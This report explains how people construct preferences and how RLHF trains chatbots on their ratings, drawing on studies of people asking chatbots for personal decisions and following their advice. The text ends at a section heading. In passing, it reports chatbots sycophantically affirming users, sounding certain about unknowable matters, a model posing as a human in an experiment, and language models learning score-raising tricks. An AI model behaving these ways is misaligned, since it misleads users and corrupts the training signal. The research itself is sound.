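# Which preferences AI is aligned to when people ask AI what they want

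## How preferences are formed and how AI systems are trained on them

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. It needs an alignment target, which is whatever the system should serve. The usual target is people's preferences, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the dominant practice in the field. Preferences are a practical target because a developer can show people two answers, ask which they like better, and train the system to produce more of the kind they pick.

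Asking people what they want works best if they already have a preference to report. Since around 1970, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often don't, and form one only when somebody asks or when they have to choose. Researchers call this a constructed preference. Many people now form some of their preferences while talking to a chatbot, so an AI system may be helping to shape the preferences it is meant to be aligned to.

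Take a nurse in Leeds who has an offer of a two-year post in Melbourne and does not know whether she wants it. One evening she asks a chatbot. What follows could run in a loop:

1. The conversation. The chatbot sets out considerations in some order, and perhaps leans one way.
2. The preference. By the end of the evening the nurse wants to go.
3. The rating. She presses the thumbs-up button, because the answer fits what she now wants.
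4. The training. The developer uses her rating, along with a great many others, to train the next version, which becomes slightly more likely to answer in the same way.
5. The next conversation. Somebody else with an offer abroad asks the new version, and gets the kind of answer that the nurse liked.

Only the first step can be observed directly. The second assumes that the nurse arrived without a preference and that the chatbot, rather than her sister or a night's sleep, gave her one. The third assumes that her rating reflects the new preference rather than good manners or a well-organized answer. The fourth assumes that the developer trains on users' ratings and that those ratings change how the model handles personal questions. The fifth assumes that the next person is as undecided as she was. Any of these assumptions could be false, and the loop closes only if all of them are true. The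 evidence on training with users' ratings comes later in this report. The psychological research behind the second step began long before chatbots existed.

### Choosing a bet and pricing a bet

In psychology, an elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state or show a preference, such as asking them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Standard economic theory treats these procedures as interchangeable, so a person who likes one thing better than another should choose it, rate it higher and ask more money for it.

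Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. One pair consisted of a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected value of a bet is what it would pay on average over many plays:

- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.96 − $0.01 = $3.95
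- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $5.28 − $1.34 = $3.94

The two bets are therefore worth the same on average, to within a cent. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play in each of several such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Indifference does not explain it, since the students rated the strength of their choices at 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Carelessness does not explain it either. Under the best-fitting model of random error, mismatches in the two directions should have been equally common,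 but the predicted kind, choosing the safe bet and pricing the long shot higher, made up 42.5% of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to the difficulty of the arithmetic. A person naming a price starts from the $16, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it down for the poor odds, usually by too little. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting number and can compare them feature by feature, which gives the odds more weight. Selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value. When another group named buying prices instead, the average fell to a few cents below expected value, and reversals became less common but did not disappear.

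In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, saw every pair three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the final one. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Somebody could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, buy that back for 400, and start again 150 points richer. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three only after the experimenters explained this trap, known as a money pump. The other two still refused, and insisted that both sets of answers were what they really felt.

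### From gambles to careers

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes how economists tried to get rid of the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them. The reversals persisted, and neither raising the stakes nor putting the cash on the desk in front of the participant removed them.

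This also happens outside gambling. In one problem Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their numbers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives in only 4% of cases. When choosing, people seem to favour whichever option is better on the most important feature, perhaps because that gives them a good reason for their choice, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh one feature against another.

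A change of wording can have a similar effect, which psychologists call framing. In the best-known case, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. 72% chose the certain option. When a second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

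Slovic concluded that people facing important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options build a preference on the spot, using whatever strategy the question prompts, rather than consulting a master list. His examples include gambles, homes, surgical treatments, jobs and careers, so the nurse's question is a typical case. He also warned against assuming that one method reveals the true preference. When people choose one option but put a higher price on another, nothing in the data shows that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake.

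### An orderly pattern on an arbitrary base

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that constructed preferences can be consistent, so looking for reversals will not always reveal them. Fifty-five business students looked at six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that one of their answers might lead to a real purchase.

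Students' social security numbers strongly affected how much they offered for products, although the digits had nothing to do with the products. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The students still knew which products were better without knowing what the products were worth to them. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

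Ariely and his co-authors use an example about wine to explain how prices can be both arbitrary and consistent. Suppose a student would accept any price between $5 and $30 for an average bottle. Her number happens to be 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25, and she says yes. She then hears about a rare bottle and prices it higher, because it must be worth more than the average one. Her first answer was close to arbitrary, but every later answer follows sensibly from it, so anyone who saw only her prices would think she had firm tastes.

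In a further experiment, participants said how much they would need to be paid to listen again to an unpleasant noise, so they knew exactly what they were pricing. Those who had first considered hearing it again for 10 cents later demanded about 40 cents on average, while those who had first considered 50 cents demanded about 60. The gap did not fade as participants heard the noise again during the trials.

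*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of how a stray number influences prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. The threefold gap in prices for the keyboard therefore probably overstates how much a random number affects most people. The effect was stronger when the number was not random, for instance when it looked like a price somebody else had paid. A salary or rent that a chatbot mentions in passing would be such a number, though this extrapolates from the pooled studies.

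On this evidence, a person can give consistent answers simply by remembering their earlier ones and sticking to them. This is a problem for anyone who collects preferences to train an AI system, because consistency is the natural test of whether a person means what they say.

### The order of the questions

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, is one attempt to explain what goes on in a person's head while they build a preference. According to the theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, such as "what would I gain from having this?" and "what could I do without it?", and answer them one at a time. The first question gets the richest set of answers, partly because attention declines and partly because the answers already in mind interfere with later ones.

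The theory grew out of the familiar puzzle of why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Johnson and his colleagues had people write down their thoughts while they set a price. Owners tended to start with reasons for having the object, and buyers with reasons against. When the experimenters told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared, even though the facts about the object hadn't changed.

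According to query theory, it matters whether the nurse first asks herself what Melbourne would offer or what she would leave behind in Leeds. If she thinks it over alone, her habits and circumstances determine the order. If she asks a chatbot, its reply may determine the order by opening with career prospects or with an ageing parent. This is an inference, because query theory is about questions people ask themselves, and the experiments behind it did not involve a machine that supplies the questions. The inference is fairly modest, though, since a list of pros and cons answers such questions in a particular order.

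Doctors who lay out the options and leave the decision to the patient are in a similar position to the chatbot. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that doctors can't defend this practice as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding imposing a treatment if patients construct their preferences while the doctor is informing them. In that case, the doctor is helping to build the preference that the patient's consent expresses. MacLean wanted doctors to do this knowingly, in a longer exchange and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rules for how.

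### The case for preferences that people already have

Many researchers think the constructive view claims too much. Plott, who had tried hard to eliminate the reversals, later named one rival view the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have underlying preferences but struggle to act on them in unfamiliar tasks, and their choices come to match those preferences once they have practice, feedback and a reason to take care.

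Some of the best evidence for the discovered preference hypothesis comes from the reversal experiments themselves. Slovic acknowledges that two teams eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, as the hypothesis predicts. But harsh penalties for inconsistency also teach people to be consistent, and the business students were consistent about wine too. So the market results show that reversals can be eliminated, but not whether people discovered a preference or just learned to be consistent. In any case, the nurse has no such market, because she gets one offer and no practice rounds.

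In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, accepted that context matters but argued that people are bad at judging absolute values and so rely on whatever comparison is available. He thought much of the evidence that preferences are constructed reflects this difficulty. Hardly anyone knows how firm a pillow they want in the abstract, so a label that places one pillow between two others helps them choose. They may still have a real liking for one pillow over another once they sleep on it. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, Simonson also argued that researchers often chose methods that made an effect as likely as possible but were less realistic. He called stable preferences "inherent" and thought they were common. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* gives everyday examples, such as a taste for heavy metal or cucumber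 sandwiches, or for facing forwards on a train.

*Preference construction and preference stability* replied that stable preferences are compatible with construction and that it is unclear what "inherent" means. The first point seems right, since a person can construct a preference at twenty and keep it for life. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had already looked at how constructed preferences become stable. A first-time parent buying a pushchair does not know whether a heavy one is sturdy or just a nuisance, and has to work out a preference in the shop. After hauling a heavy one around for two years, the parent knows that lightness matters most.

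In the main experiment, 84 students learned about unpleasant noises in one of four ways: reading descriptions, reading and listening, making easy choices between noises, or making hard choices that involved real trade-offs. Preferences stabilized fastest among the students who made hard choices. Two further studies found that choosing, and then choosing repeatedly, made preferences more stable.

People who have made a kind of choice often and lived with the results mostly know what they want, so asking them is a decent way to find out. This applies to people who ask a chatbot for music recommendations. The case that people construct their preferences rather than discover them is strongest when the decision is rare, complicated and new to them, as the nurse's is. Her chatbot supplies some of the material if she is constructing a preference, and if she is discovering one, it can help her find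 it or mislead her. She may not be able to tell that evening which has happened.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into a score

The training step in the loop is usually a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that already writes fluent text. The developer has this model produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person paid to compare or rate answers, picks the best one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model outputs a single number as a score. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from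 the starting model, because without one the language model tends to learn odd tricks that raise the score. No human has to look at the new answers during this stage, since the reward model stands in for the annotators.

To get from comparisons to numbers, the developer needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is that people are noisily rational: the better an option is for them, the more often they pick it, with some random slips. Formally, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility and β says how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. With just two answers, A and B, β set to 1 and the reward score r in place of utility, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula:

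P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose answer A is warm encouragement for the nurse to go to Melbourne, and answer B is a question about what she would miss in Leeds. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result. Training runs this calculation in reverse, from annotators' choices to scores. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, training adjusts the scores until the gap is close to 1. If 90 prefer A, the gap grows to about 2.2, and the last stage of training pushes the AI system harder towards encouragement.

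The formula handles disagreement well. It predicts that 27 annotators out of 100 will pick B, and it treats their choices as noise around a real difference in quality. It makes a more demanding assumption, that each answer has a fixed value for the person rating it. That value exists before the comparison, and neither the comparison nor the way the question is asked changes it. When developers pool comparisons from many annotators, as they normally do, the formula also treats the whole group as one person with one set of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that reward learning treats preferences as static, complete and independent of context and of other people.

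In the road-safety problem, the way the question is asked changes which programme the formula ranks higher. Using the 67% who chose the life-saving programme, the formula puts that programme 0.71 points ahead. Using the 4% from those who filled in a number instead, it puts the same programme 3.18 points behind. The programmes are identical in both cases. A larger sample would only measure each of these contradictory answers more precisely, because random errors average out over many annotators but a bias created by the question does not.

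Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two ways to try to correct for such biases by building them into the model of the annotator. The first uses a list of known biases, which will miss the unknown ones. The second learns people's biases and preferences together from their behaviour, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two, including the absurd one in which people are perfectly efficient at getting what they do not want. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it also assumes that a reward function describes what people prefer.

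For much of what annotators judge in RLHF, the idea that a comparison reveals a fixed value is close enough to the truth to be useful. They can see that one piece of code runs and another crashes, or that one summary leaves out the main point. The idea is weakest for answers to personal questions like the nurse's, where an annotator judges advice about somebody else's life with no experience of the decision and perhaps no view on it until the two answers appear on the screen. Researchers can test whether annotators give the same verdict twice in such cases.

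The nurse's thumbs-up has the advantage of coming from the person whose life is being discussed, but she has seen only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. She also gives it on the evening of the conversation, before she has spent a day in Melbourne.

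## How often people ask chatbots for judgements and decisions

Users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document. Nearly half of those conversations are about relationships and other problems with people. An employee gave the document to the *New York Times*, which reported it on 29 November 2026. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's article. OpenAI has not published the figure. Its staff had reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that the chatbot sometimes sounded certain about things nobody could know, such as when a user asked "Will he love me again?"

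Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Around 6% sought personal guidance, such as whether to take a job offer, leave a relationship or move to a new city. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that health made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The 6% and the 15% aren't directly comparable because they come from different products and use different definitions of advice. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 28.1% of ChatGPT requests were for "practical advice", which is another category again.

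The share is larger when researchers count people instead of conversations. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% used it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. Twelve percent did so very often, and 45% never did.

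None of these figures separates people who want material for a decision from people who want the chatbot to make it.

### Four oracle roles and their alternatives

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that difference in *LLMs as Oracles*. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and using one as an oracle means asking it to make a judgement or decision about a subjective personal question. The researchers identified four tasks that people bring to a chatbot, two about their beliefs and two about their actions. For each task, they described an oracle role and an alternative in which the user still makes the judgement. The example prompts are from the paper.

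| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others (belief) | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging what is right or appropriate (belief) | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
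| Choosing what to do (action) | Decision-maker: "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist: "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Expressing oneself to others (action) | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

The nurse is asking for a decision-maker if she types "Should I take the job in Melbourne?" and for a strategist if she types "What would change for me if I went?", since a strategist's role includes working out consequences without choosing between them. The researchers left out factual questions, fiction and business writing. They also left out messages in which people only describe how they feel, because they could not tell from the text alone whether the writer wanted advice.

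Whether something counts as an oracle prompt depends on its wording, and some ordinary questions qualify. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts, while "List common reasons for procrastination" does not, although most people would ask a friend the first question without meaning to delegate their judgement.

Because there were more than 200,000 messages to sort, the researchers used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign each message one of the eight roles or mark it as not applicable. To check the model's labels, two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages, a sample that deliberately over-represented the rarer roles. The model's labels matched one annotator's on 72% of messages and the other's on 74%, compared with 11% expected from random guessing. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored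 0.67 and 0.71 against the two annotators, about the same as the 0.67 they scored against each other.

The AI judge was much less reliable on the interpreter role. Of 30 messages it assigned to that role, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14. The annotators thought many of the rest were requests for an evaluator, which still count as oracle use, but that some were not personal questions. Across the whole sample, the AI judge found 120 oracle prompts and the annotators found 108 and 106, so the oracle shares below may be a little too high.

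### What people typed

The researchers applied the AI judge to three collections of messages:

- WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. After keeping only English prompts with some personal or subjective element, the researchers had 60,376, of which 18% were subjective personal questions in one of the eight roles.
- ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote to more than 20 different models, collected in 2026. Here the share was 38%.
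- The third collection consists of 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026 and later donated. Of these, 30,645 were subjective personal questions, or about 22%.

These shares are not estimates of how often chatbot users in general ask personal questions. The 18% is a share of prompts that had already passed a filter for personal content. All the donors regularly used chatbots for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. Of the 139 people who qualified to donate, only 52 completed the study.

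How people phrased their questions depended heavily on the task. When they asked about beliefs, more than 90% of their prompts in both public collections were oracle prompts. For example, they nearly always asked what a text message meant rather than asking for several possible readings. The oracle share was 44% in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace when people were choosing what to do, and 56% and 52% when they wanted help expressing themselves. The donated messages followed the same pattern. In more than half of the prompts about problems like the nurse's, then, people asked for options or consequences and kept the choice for themselves, at least in how they worded the prompt.

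In ThoughtTrace, people aged 34 and under wrote oracle prompts at a higher rate than older people, and men at a higher rate than women. The rate was also higher among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who did not use it regularly, but only age and gender still predicted oracle use after the researchers accounted for several traits together. Younger donors also had a higher rate than older donors, but the difference could have been due to chance. In Britain, Enock and Margetts also found that younger people were more likely to seek personal support from chatbots, but women were more likely than men to do so. This is consistent with ThoughtTrace, because women could bring personal problems to a chatbot more often while men more often ask it for the answer.

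### Whether oracle use is growing

Among the donors' subjective personal questions, the odds that a question was an oracle prompt rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). At that rate, a donor who worded half of their personal questions as oracle prompts one year (odds of 1 to 1) would word 58% of them that way the next (odds of 1.4 to 1). The estimate compares each donor only with their own earlier messages, so the rise does not come from keener users joining over time.

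Oracle prompts stayed roughly flat as a share of everything the donors typed, including factual questions and fiction. The odds ratio was 1.09, which could easily be due to chance. The share stayed flat partly because the donors asked for less and less ghost-writing. Without the two writing roles, the oracle share of all messages rose, with an odds ratio of 1.30 a year. The number of messages from a typical donor doubled every year, and the number of oracle prompts grew 2.27-fold.

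WildChat shows no significant overall rise on either measure, though it covers only 14 months and ends in May 2024. Among its personal questions, the shares of interpreter and evaluator prompts rose, while the share of strategist prompts fell. If the writing roles are left out, the oracle share of personal questions rises in WildChat too.

The evidence of growth is better for judgements than for decisions. Over the whole period, the odds that a donor's personal question was a decision-maker prompt rose by a factor of 1.24 a year. But in the last two years, across all messages about work or relationships, requests for decisions did not change significantly in either area, while the odds of an evaluator prompt roughly doubled each year in relationships and rose almost as fast in work. Interpreter prompts rose fastest over the full period, with an odds ratio of 1.76 a year, but the AI judge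 also got this label wrong most often. It tended to apply the label because of a message's topic, so some of the rise could mean that donors wrote more about their relationships.

Chatbots also changed a lot between 2022 and 2026, and the researchers could not fully separate changes in the users from changes in the models.

### Donors who saw their own records

Before uploading their records, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Overall, they ranked decision-maker third, but it was the most common role in their records. They ranked deliberator second, but it was second to last in the records. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles.

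Part of this may be a misunderstanding, because the survey described the deliberator role as helping the donor get more information to make a judgement, and people could reasonably say that about almost any question they ask a chatbot. Still, 51 of the 52 donors accepted the analysis as accurate after seeing it alongside examples from their own conversations, and 35 expressed surprise. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. Another asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" A third said they let AI decide when they were stressed or facing big decisions, and worked things out themselves when life returned to normal.

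When asked what one change they would make, 19 donors said they would use AI less as an oracle, 7 wanted to use AI more and 6 wanted no change. When asked how a chatbot should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. The study ended after these questions, so nobody knows whether the 19 made the change.

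A developer who wanted to give these people what they prefer would get different answers from their prompts and their survey responses. The survey answer is more considered, but it is not necessarily the real one. The donors gave it just after seeing five screens of charts that divided their prompts into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second description is more flattering. Slovic's warning about choices and prices applies here too.

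Cheng and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the wording of the question changed what people chose. They trained four small language models to give fewer verdicts, then showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the retrained version. When asked which they preferred, people chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time. A second group, told to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, chose it 53.1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the original model's answer leads by 0.16 points in the first group and trails by 0.12 in the second. The 53.1% result is too close to an even split to show that people favoured the retrained model, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Annotators who compare answers for RLHF are usually asked something closer to the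 first question. An existing reward model also gave lower scores to the models that had moved furthest away from verdicts.

### What encourages people to ask

In a preregistered experiment, 520 people each discussed a personal decision they had not yet made, such as whether to take a job offer. The researchers told one group that they were talking to an AI and the other that they were talking to another participant. Both groups talked to an AI model, which the researchers had instructed to pose as a person with the second group. Oracle prompts made up 20.0% of the first group's messages and 11.1% of the second group's.

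The label may not explain all of that difference, because a model playing a human also writes differently. The researchers therefore looked at each participant's second message, sent after only one reply, and found a similar gap (16.9% versus 7.9%), though even one reply could have influenced what people asked. Within the AI group, people who had described AI more warmly beforehand were more likely to write at least one oracle prompt.

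A chatbot's manner also seems to affect how often people ask it for judgements. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed them, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle prompts made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, against 4.4% to the balanced one. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, therefore can't explain the difference. The sycophantic and challenging chatbots both gave more verdicts than the balanced one, so people may learn to ask for verdicts from a chatbot that keeps giving them, whether kind or harsh.

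The effect is small, about one extra oracle prompt in every hundred messages, and it did not grow detectably faster with one chatbot than with another over the three weeks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that giving verdicts leads users to ask for more, and that users' approval then feeds both the verdicts and the requests back into training. This resembles the loop that began with the nurse, but it is a hypothesis they did not test.

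### What a prompt leaves out

An oracle prompt does not show whether the person already had a preference, or what they did with the answer. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven heavy users for *Beyond Tools* and found very different intentions behind similar requests. One student asked ChatGPT what to wear to a conference because she wanted approval for jeans. She also asked it about impulse purchases she knew were a bad idea, because she wanted to be told so. Another student asked ChatGPT about his impulse purchases, rather than his friends, because he expected it to approve them. The first student also sometimes let ChatGPT make entire decisions, including where to live, when she could not make up her mind.

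When the nurse types "Should I take the job in Melbourne?", she may be constructing a preference, looking for permission to act on one, or hoping to be talked out of it. The answer might also help her discover what she wants. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's emotional reactions to a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. If the chatbot tells the nurse to stay in Leeds and she is disappointed, she has learned that she wants to go. The reply has then moved her towards Melbourne, although the conversation would suggest that it moved her towards staying.

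In the 520-person experiment, participants reported which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Those who wrote at least one oracle prompt shifted by 1.16 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the rest, but they may have been the least settled to begin with. People who knew they were talking to an AI wrote many more oracle prompts than those who thought they were talking to a person, yet the two groups shifted by almost the same amount. A shift in leaning at the end of a short chat also doesn't show that someone would accept a job, so researchers would have to follow people after the conversation to learn whether they act on what a chatbot tells them.

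## Trials in which people took AI advice about their lives and money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, had British adults talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes about a personal problem. Two to three weeks later, it asked them whether they had followed the chatbot's advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

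### The UK trial

Participants first answered questions about their mood, well-being and circumstances, and picked health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed their chosen topic with a chatbot, and the researchers varied its instructions in three ways:

- Safety: the chatbot had either minimal safety instructions or fuller ones based on methods from psychological therapy.
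- Actionability: it gave either steps the person could take or more general advice.
- Personalisation: it either had or lacked the participant's demographic details and survey answers.

Each of the three features had two versions, which made eight combinations, one for each of the first eight groups. The ninth group, the control, talked to a chatbot about their hobbies and interests. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. A second AI model screened every reply and replaced any it classified as harmful.

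The researchers have since expanded the trial from one chatbot to three. Two Japanese summaries, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* (Yamashita [山下], 2026) and *AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026), give the main figures from the latest version.

| | First version (November 2025) | Latest version (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Chatbots | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
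| Followed the advice, personal problems | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3% |
| Followed the advice, hobbies (control) | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed advice on health | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| Followed advice on relationships | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Followed advice on careers | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| Followed advice on very severe problems | 62% | 64% |
| Followed high-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |
| Would have seen a potentially harmful reply without the filter | 22 people | 73 people |

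The rates by topic come from a separate analysis, so they don't average out to the overall figure.

In the latest version, people who had talked about a personal problem were 19 to 24 percentage points more likely to say they had followed the chatbot's advice than people who had talked about a hobby. More than half of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, which shows how readily people try a chatbot's suggestions in general, or say they do. But it does not show what people with a health or career problem would have done without a chatbot. Someone who already planned to see a doctor, and whose chatbot recommended seeing one, counts as having followed the advice. The trial would have needed a group with the same problems and no advice to estimate how many such people there were.

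All these rates are self-reported, and the researchers did not check what participants did. A participant who took one small step out of five could honestly say yes, and others could have said yes to be polite to the researchers.

The rates were still high for serious matters. The researchers measured the severity of a problem by combining participants' own ratings with an AI model's. They scored the stakes of the advice by how consequential the suggested action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. Moving to Melbourne would score highly on all three, but less drastic advice could also count as high-stakes. Most people given high-stakes advice said they had acted on it, despite the warning to be cautious. Everyone got the warning, so the trial can't show whether it made any difference.

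Personalisation was the only one of the three features that reliably changed how many people followed the advice. In the first version, it raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The personalised chatbots did not make more suggestions per conversation, so the number of suggestions probably does not explain the increase. A chatbot that knows someone's age, job and worries might suggest steps that suit them better, or make ordinary steps sound as though they do. There is some evidence that people weigh the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor.

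The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Well-being rose right after people discussed either a problem or a hobby, though it was lower in the problem groups than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, it had returned to its starting level in both, with all three chatbots. People who said they had followed the advice reported some improvement, but Yamashita notes that people who had followed advice about a hobby did too. These results are weak evidence that the advice failed to get people what they wanted, because three weeks is a short time to change jobs or repair a marriage, and a person can get what they want without scoring higher on a well-being questionnaire.

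### Advice about donations and spending

Researchers can watch what people do with money instead of relying on self-reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without any advice. Participants had an incentive to choose as they really wished. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts, stated their opinions more often and gave more reasons for their recommendations. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups, so participants' high opinion of the advice was a poor guide to whether it had changed their decision.

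Advice did affect behaviour in a trial of household spending. Economists have long found that people's expectations about inflation affect their spending less than standard models predict. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, suspected that many households don't know how to act on their expectations. Someone who thinks prices will rise faster could buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move savings out of the bank, but may do nothing if they can't tell which makes sense for them.

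In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil recruited about 4,000 Americans and assigned them at random to four arms:

| | No conversation | Conversation with an AI assistant, up to five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No inflation figure | Control | Advice only |
| Told the past inflation rate | Information only | Information and advice |

The inflation figure was meant to change people's expectations, and the conversation was meant to change how they acted on them. Comparing "information only" with the control shows how spending responds to new information without advice, and comparing "information and advice" with "advice only" shows how it responds with advice. In a made-up example, if the inflation figure raised planned monthly spending by $30 among people who had no conversation and by $10 among people who had one, the advice would have reduced the response by $20.

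Most people asked the assistant about their household budget, and it generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation hardly affected how uncertain people were about inflation, how they explained it, or how well they understood economic concepts. Gorodnichenko and Heil take this as a sign that people can expect something to happen without having a plan for dealing with it.

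So the assistant seems to have changed what people did without teaching them much economics. Some presumably took its recommendation on trust, as people do with accountants. That may be sensible, but they agreed to a plan they were no better able to judge than before.

Such advice also depends partly on who is asking and how. *AI Financial Advice* collected prompts about spending and investing from a representative sample of people, then simulated a lifetime of following the answers from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. In the simulation, people built up larger savings, put more money into diversified share funds and held fewer shares as they aged, roughly in line with economic theory. But the model recommended different shareholdings to men and women. Two-thirds of the gap came from differences in the prompts men and women wrote, and one-third from gender labels. So a woman who followed the advice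 might end up with a different portfolio from a man who wanted the same things.

### Learning how to get something and coming to want something else

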